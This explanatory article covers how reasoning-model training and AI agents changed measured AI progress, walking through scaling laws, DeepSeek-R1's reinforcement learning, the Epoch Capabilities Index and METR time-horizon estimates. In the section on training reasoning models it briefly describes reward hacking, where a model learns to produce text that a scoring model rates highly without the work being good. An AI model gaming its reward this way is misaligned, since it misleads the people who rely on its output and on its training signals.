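# How the Move from Reasoning Models to AI Agents Affects Forecasts of AI Progress

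## How language models came to reason and to act

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Until 2024, AI companies improved these models mainly by training them on more text with more computing power. Since then, gains have also come from training models to reason at length before they answer, and from agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little human help. Forecasters of AI progress mostly extend past trends, so they need to know whether the newer methods changed the pace and whether further changes of this kind will arrive on a predictable schedule.

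### Pretraining and its scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers give the network text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and much of the structure of whatever the text describes. A shorter round of training on sample questions and answers then makes it follow instructions.

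The usual measure of success is the loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes and found that the loss falls as a power law in the compute (computing power) used in training, provided that developers divide it well between a bigger network and more text. The exponent was about −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Each further cut of 11% takes another tenfold increase, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Improving models with more parameters, text and compute is called pretraining scaling.

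Later versions of the formula add a floor below which the loss cannot fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the loss as L = L∞ + A × C^−α, where C can stand for compute, A and α are constants that researchers fit to data, and L∞ is the floor. Some error always remains because human text is never fully predictable, so more compute reduces only the second term.

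These formulas are fits to past training runs, and researchers have had to revise them. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most extra compute on larger networks. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that large networks needed far more text than that advice implied. It tested this with Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier network four times as large, and outperformed it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) later used the Chinchilla formula to extrapolate from smaller training runs to larger ones, and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

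Forecasters also cannot read a model's abilities directly from its loss, whether or not those abilities appear suddenly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some skills seemed to appear suddenly once networks passed a certain size, although critics replied that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look like a jump. High-quality human text is also running short, which has given developers a reason to look for other ways to improve models.

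### Chain of thought

One source of gains needed no training. A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, about two operations per parameter, whether the question is easy or hard. If it must answer a word problem immediately, it has to do all the working within the calculation for a token or two. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this limit by changing the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. They put a few worked examples before the question, with the intermediate steps written out. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example before it gave only an answer, but when the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

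Intermediate steps of this kind are called a chain of thought. The model uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one, much as a person uses scratch paper. When Wei and colleagues had a model print a row of dots in place of the steps, or give its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps. Both the content of the steps and their position before the answer therefore mattered, and extra computation alone does not explain the benefit. At the time, the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

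Chains of thought also gave developers a new way to use compute. A longer chain takes more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it.

### Training a reasoning model

Prompting draws on habits a model has picked up from human text. A reasoning model gets further training, mainly by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. The American company OpenAI introduced one, o1, in September 2024 but described its method only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero, the simplest model in that paper, shows most clearly how the training works.

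Training starts from an ordinary pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A simple program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the submitted code against tests. It also checks that the model put its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but it doesn't score the reasoning. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds with 32 problems in each, so it made more than five million attempts.

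The adjustment weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

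Although nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes similar behavior in o1, which learned to correct its mistakes and to drop an approach that was not working. The announcement also reports that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.

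Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favours mathematics and code because it depends on automatic checks. A computer can compare numbers or run tests millions of times at little cost, but an essay or a business plan has no answer key. Developers can train a second model to score such work as people would, but the model being trained may then learn to produce text that scores well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use scoring models for reasoning problems. R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used only automatic checks, remained weak at writing and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek did use a scoring model to make the finished R1 more helpful in general, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in the final training stage.

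### From reasoning model to agent

A reasoning model by itself still only returns text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model (van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness). The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a program that runs code. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. An agent is a model that runs in this loop until the task is done.

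The scaffold also has to supply memory, because a language model retains nothing between calls. Any information it needs about earlier steps must be in the text it receives. That text has a maximum length, and in the standard design the computation needed to process it grows with the square of its length. Long tasks therefore require summaries of earlier steps, or notes in files that the agent can look up later. Models can also often describe a procedure correctly but make mistakes when carrying it out themselves. With tools, an agent can write the procedure as a program and have the computer run it.

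Developers can build an agent around an unchanged model, or they can train the model itself to act as an agent. The method is again reinforcement learning, but each attempt is now a sequence of actions and results, and developers may check it only at the end, for example by testing the finished program. This makes training harder, because if an attempt has forty actions, a single score gives little information about which ones mattered. Some researchers use this kind of training to teach agents what to keep in memory. Van Duijn and colleagues note that few published works report how to keep such training stable.

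### One bug, three systems

Suppose an online shop offers 10% off goods but not delivery. A customer who orders £50 of goods with £5 delivery should pay £50, but the shop's program charges £49.50. The owner pastes the pricing code into a basic language model and asks it to fix the error. The model starts writing new code immediately. It might well make the program round the total to the nearest pound, which gives £50 for this order but wrong totals for many others.

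A reasoning model first works through the order in its chain of thought. It calculates that £50 plus £5 is £55 and that 10% off £55 leaves £49.50, so it concludes that the code must be discounting the delivery charge too. It also considers rounding as an explanation, but drops the idea because rounding gives the wrong total for a second order. Then it moves the discount ahead of the delivery charge and checks that £45 plus £5 is £50. This correctly fixes the code the owner pasted in. But the shop's refund routine, in another file, still uses the old formula, so refunds will now be wrong.

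An agent may contain the same reasoning model. The agent's scaffold lets the model open the shop's files and run the shop's tests. The model makes the same repair, runs the tests and gets an error from the refund routine. It searches the files for the old formula, corrects it and runs the tests again. When they pass, it stops.

The agent needed more steps to get there, and it could go wrong at each one. If every step succeeds with probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, a task of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 95% per step, a task of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate that a model can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows 69 steps, and 99.9% allows 693. This gain of less than one percentage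 point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

This formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that errors are never repaired, but real agents break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial task of keeping a running total of numbers from a list, and planted errors in the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, though reasoning models did not show this effect.

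An agent is more likely to finish a long task, however, if it can repair its mistakes. If an agent fails at 5% of its steps but fixes four out of five failures, only 1% of steps do lasting harm, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Reasoning helps with repairs because error messages rarely show what caused the error. In the shop example, the failed test showed that refunds were wrong, and the agent used its chain of thought to connect this with the formula it had just changed. An agent can't repair some mistakes, such as deleting a file that has no copy.

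Agents run on reasoning models rather than replacing them, and both depend on pretraining. The two stages therefore overlap, although OpenAI's five-level scale of AI progress places agents one level above reasoners. When a new agent completes longer tasks than the last one, the gain may come from better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, more inference compute or a better scaffold. This makes it hard to say how much any one shift in method (a change in the main source of gains) contributed.

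### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The choice of level can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

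The forecast date for any target depends on how far there is to go and on the assumed rate of progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the growth of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It multiplies three yearly growth rates: 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware and 3-fold for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10.

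Suppose a target needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, reaching the target will take three years. Without better algorithms, growth would be about fourfold a year and it would take five. Some estimates put the algorithmic gains alone at sixfold a year, which would shorten the time to little more than two years. It is harder to establish how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, and reasoning and agents may have changed that relationship. If they permanently raised the rate of progress, forecasts that extend the older trend will be too late, but if the gain was one-off, extending the recent burst will give dates that are too early.

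## Combined benchmark scores before and after reasoning models

To tell a lasting change of pace from a one-off gain, forecasters need a measure of ability that covers several years. Researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks they give to each new model. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and some within months, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. Very hard benchmarks can't distinguish between early models, which all score close to zero even when their abilities differ greatly.

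### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They give each model m a single number for its ability, C_m. Each benchmark b has two numbers, a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

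A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb from near zero to near 100% as ability rises. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2 and difficulties of 130 and 155.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 1% |
| 140 | 88% | 5% |
| 150 | 98% | 27% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 73% |

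Ability rises by 10 points from each row to the next. Over the same rows, scores on the easier benchmark rise by 38, 10 and 2 percentage points, which could suggest that progress is stalling, while scores on the harder one rise by 4, 22 and 46, which could suggest a take-off. The formula can also be used to calculate ability from a single score. A new model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark has an ability of about 160, even if it hasn't been tested on the easier one.

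Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to search for the values that best predicted those scores. The method depends on some models having been tested on more than one benchmark, because their scores show how much harder one benchmark is than another. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force ability to rise steadily over time.

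Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. These two values are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task that an agent could complete. Old scores can shift slightly when new results are added, because Epoch AI refits all the data together.

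A single combined score cannot describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than their ability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models showed the reverse. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and companies can train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind.

### A bend in April 2024

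Epoch AI used the index to look for a change in the pace of progress between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 149 models in the data, 17 had the highest score to date when they came out. Epoch AI fitted their scores with a line that changes slope once, at a date called the breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

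A bent line nearly always fits better than a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard criteria that penalise each extra number. The bent line scored better on both, with weights of evidence of about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. Epoch AI also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

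Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on their own version of the scale and found a 1.95-fold speed-up, also in April 2024. The two findings are far from independent, because both analyses use much the same benchmark results. To check how often their procedure gives false positives, Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which ability grew at a constant rate. The procedure still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. An apparent acceleration in so few data points is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

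In September 2026, Epoch AI grouped the models by type instead of by date, fitting one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning training. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would take more than three years at the slower rate and about 17 months at the faster one. It actually took under 14 months, because reasoning models also started from a higher level. When the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a difference equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

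### Four measures and eight curves

Progress might follow a shape other than a bent line or a pair of lines. If ability has been accelerating smoothly, a bent line will still fit better than a straight one, but its breakpoint won't mark a sudden change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared how well eight curves fit four measures of ability.

The first measure was the ECI. The second was the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, which the research organisation METR measures mainly on software tasks. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. It built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, using a logistic formula like the one above but applied to single questions. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that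 models solve by writing code.

The eight curves below are ordered by how fast progress grows under each one. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Two lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A constant rate for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
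| Line with a possible bend | Two joined segments, or one line if the bend does not earn its place | A constant rate that may change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises more and more gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
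| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A rate that keeps rising in proportion to the progress so far |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to only the early models, measured its errors on later models, then added the next data point and repeated. The main test was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also dropped data points in turn to check whether a different curve would then perform best. It prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster. The overall conclusions were the same in all four.

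On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up relative to a single line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across these three measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The result does not establish the shape of the curve, because on any one measure several of the accelerating curves forecast about as well as the two lines. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecast dates, since two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its present rate, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it will keep getting faster. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to and could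 not have known when the first would appear.

Scores on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fit them best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. First, the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, so the training may have helped less. Second, the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which may be too little to reveal a change in trend. If the first explanation is right, the speed-up depends on how closely a task resembles the training, and the ECI overstates how general it was. If the second is right, the WeirdML result is nearly uninformative. The study does not establish which explanation is right, though the three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning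 best.

### What caused the speed-up

The dates do not fit neatly with the obvious cause, the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, five months after the breakpoint in the ECI. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even its latest date comes before o1-preview. For METR's data, Epoch AI's fit shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024, just after o1-preview, but other analysts' fits have put the break in early 2024.

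Part of the puzzle comes from the fitting method, which lets the trend line bend but not jump. Such a line must start climbing early to reach a higher level in time. Epoch AI's separate lines for the two kinds of model, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was on sale. The method could therefore put the bend in early 2024 even if reasoning models caused the whole speed-up, so the early breakpoint is weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

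The scores of models without reasoning training are a more serious difficulty. In the same data, the best of these models scored 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4) and 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus). A year later, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. The line of 6 points a year therefore averages a nearly flat year with a year of 11 points. Training to write long chains of thought cannot directly explain the 11-point gain. The flat year is uncertain, since GPT-4's score could be off by 4 or 5 points. It also followed a gain of about 7 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released a year apart.

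METR's results show a similar pattern. In the figures that Epoch AI used, the time horizon was about 7 minutes for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 19 minutes for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reasoning model o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still without reasoning training, reached 30 in October. The uncertainty ranges of the last three models overlap heavily, so their order is uncertain, but a large part of the rise came before o1-preview. Later reasoning models had longer time horizons than these, with o1 at 39 minutes in December and o3 at 91 the following April.

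Epoch AI lists three changes in those months: more inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models that write out their reasoning. It notes that these overlapped but were distinct. Reinforcement learning on code could have improved a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet without teaching it to reason at length, which would explain why the speed-up started early. Companies publish too little about their training for anyone to confirm this.

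Sorting models by kind cannot separate these causes either. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its lines for the two kinds overlap for less than six months. Comparing them largely means comparing 2023–24 with 2025–26, and the result would also reflect anything else that improved in the meantime, such as training data or compute. The public scores support the claim that progress sped up during 2024 and that reasoning models have kept up the faster pace since, but they do not show that reasoning training caused all of the speedup.

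### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

A second acceleration would matter as much to forecasters as the first. The debate about one began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with striking skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. However, outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale put it roughly on trend, at about 161.

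Todd at first treated these as two indexes that disagreed, perhaps because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that both figures rest on the same data from Anthropic, which the writer Ramez Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. The main difference, then, is which models Mythos Preview is compared with. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* summarises Naam's conclusion that Mythos Preview broke the trend among Anthropic's models because the company had been well behind OpenAI and had now moved narrowly ahead.

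Epoch AI's later scores fit this account. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in November 2025, about 4 points below the trend for reasoning models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below it in February 2026. A score of 161 in early April would have been 1 or 2 points above it. Anthropic's scores had risen faster than the trend, while the field as a whole advanced at its usual rate.

The conversion is open to question. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed that Naam's analysis was meaningful. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, the company's index uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and is only sparsely linked to the public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Most of those benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain.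 Todd adds that Anthropic set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, so the estimate of 161 was probably slightly too high.

An average over many benchmarks can also hide a jump in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, on which Anthropic's Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models tend to score higher on software, and lower on mathematics, than their overall ECI would suggest. An index with more software tasks would rate them more highly.

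Todd considered four explanations for the jump. First, it might be a fluke or a lagging company catching up. Second, Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not repeat with every model. Mythos Preview's price was about five times higher, which suggested a much larger network. Third, the model might have learned general skills that make ever longer tasks feasible. Fourth, AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Either of the last two would lead to further acceleration, but Todd found the first two more plausible. As a test, Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases also landed above the ECI trend.

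Later models scored close to the line. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in late April, 1.6 points above the line, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above. Epoch AI included both models when it fitted the line, which pulls the line towards them. But o1 was just as far above the line in December 2024, and the line doesn't curve upward at its end. Short periods are especially misleading here. The best score rose by almost 9 points in the five months to late April, a rate of 20 points a year, and then by less than 1 point up to mid-August.

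Later models raised the best score much further. Epoch AI's catalogue entry *GPT-5.2* lists the best score to date as 173. The September line, extended to mid-November, gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record-setting model, so 173 is near the top of the range. Refitting explains some of the 5-point difference, since GPT-5.2's score rose from 153.3 in the September data to 155 in the catalogue. That leaves the best model roughly 3 to 5 points above the line, or three to four months of progress.

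The gain over the summer's best score is large, but one high record after a flat summer does not establish a new trend. It may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index, yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. As of early December 2026, the public scores are consistent with a second acceleration but could also occur without one. If the pace did double to 28 points a year in November, the best score would pass 185 by the middle of 2027, compared with about 177 on the September line.

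## How long a task AI agents can complete

METR's time horizon is an amount of human working time, so it is easier to picture than a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. METR also has estimates for models going back to 2019, so forecasters can compare the pace of progress before and after reasoning models arrived. But converting an agent's test results into hours takes several steps, and each can introduce errors.

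### From timed experts to a success curve

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR adopted in January 2026, has 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take a person anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours.

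METR then pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can. Usually about four people try each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, in 60 and 240 minutes, the task's human time is √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

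METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the next step, testing the agents. METR puts a model in a scaffold, tunes the set-up on a few practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each of the remaining tasks, with limits on time and tokens. A program marks each run as a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

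ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The constant β sets how quickly that chance falls with each doubling of task length, and α sets how high the curve starts. At a 50% chance, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = α/β. At 80%, the left side is ln(4), or about 1.39.

For example, METR estimated in August 2025 that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% horizon is 2.45 doublings longer than the 80% horizon, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57, and α is about 4.0. These two constants give a predicted success rate for a task of any length.

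| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 32 hours | 10% |

METR's curve falls more gently than the formula for chains of steps, p^t, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake at every step. If GPT-5 had the same 50% horizon but a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a human, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and it would complete only 9% of eight-hour tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two kinds of curve on mathematical programming problems. Both gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. The paper treats METR's curve as a convenient summary of results on one benchmark rather than an account of how agents fail.

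The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. The curve has only two constants, so METR cannot fit its top and bottom separately. Kwa (2026), in a METR note on the limits of time horizons, points out that an agent can get a lower 80% horizon by improving at very long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a statistical model of task difficulty and concluded that the published 80% horizons were off by an order of magnitude.

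Even the 50% figure can seem inconsistent with the raw results. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet had a horizon of only 59 minutes because its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the curve down. shash42 also objected that people were drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks.

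### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, partly because they often write the code in one go and look up less.

The agent's even chance of completing a two-hour task is also an average across tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a task of this length, trying again will often not help.

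METR compares agents with human contractors who, like the agents, start each task without any background, much as a freelancer or a new employee would. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert needs. A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

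A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't carry over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer. Together, the results suggested a trend similar to the one in software, though each was noisy. The horizons themselves differed widely, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In video understanding, how long a task takes a human was a poor predictor of whether an AI could do it, so a time horizon has little meaning there. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, even within software.

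### From seconds to a working week

The table below gives 50% horizons for models that predate reasoning training, early reasoning models and more recent agents. The first two values come from METR's original suite, as listed in *AI Doubling Rate*. The values for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

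| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
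| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Neighbouring models often have overlapping intervals, so the table doesn't reliably show which of two similar models was better, but the overall rise is far larger than the uncertainty.

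The horizon rose unevenly. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it grew by about half a doubling in 14 months, much like the flat year on the ECI. It then grew twelvefold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 2.5 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 3.7 months.

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against model release date. The estimate depends on the start date of the fit and on which tasks are in the suite.

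| Models released from | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year. With a doubling time of 131 days the factor is about 7, and with 89 days it is about 17.

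The two columns cover largely the same models, so little of the difference between them reflects AI progress. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of GPT-4 Turbo by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The trend line became steeper because the estimates fell for early models and rose for later ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

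METR moved its tests to different software at the same time, which affected the results less. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. On the new tasks, the old and new software gave very similar horizons.

The revision also makes the evidence for a speed-up look stronger. On the original suite, the interval for models since 2023 overlaps the one for the whole period, so the faster pace could have been noise. On Time Horizon 1.1, the interval since 2023 lies just below the whole-period interval. Estimates for single years are much less stable, because only a few models set a record in any one year and a single strong release can change the estimate a lot. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates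 from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. On those figures, the speed-up was modest and came mostly in 2025.

### Why the older suite stopped working above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needs plenty of tasks that an agent fails in order to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than about 30 hours, and the best agents could already do most of its tasks.

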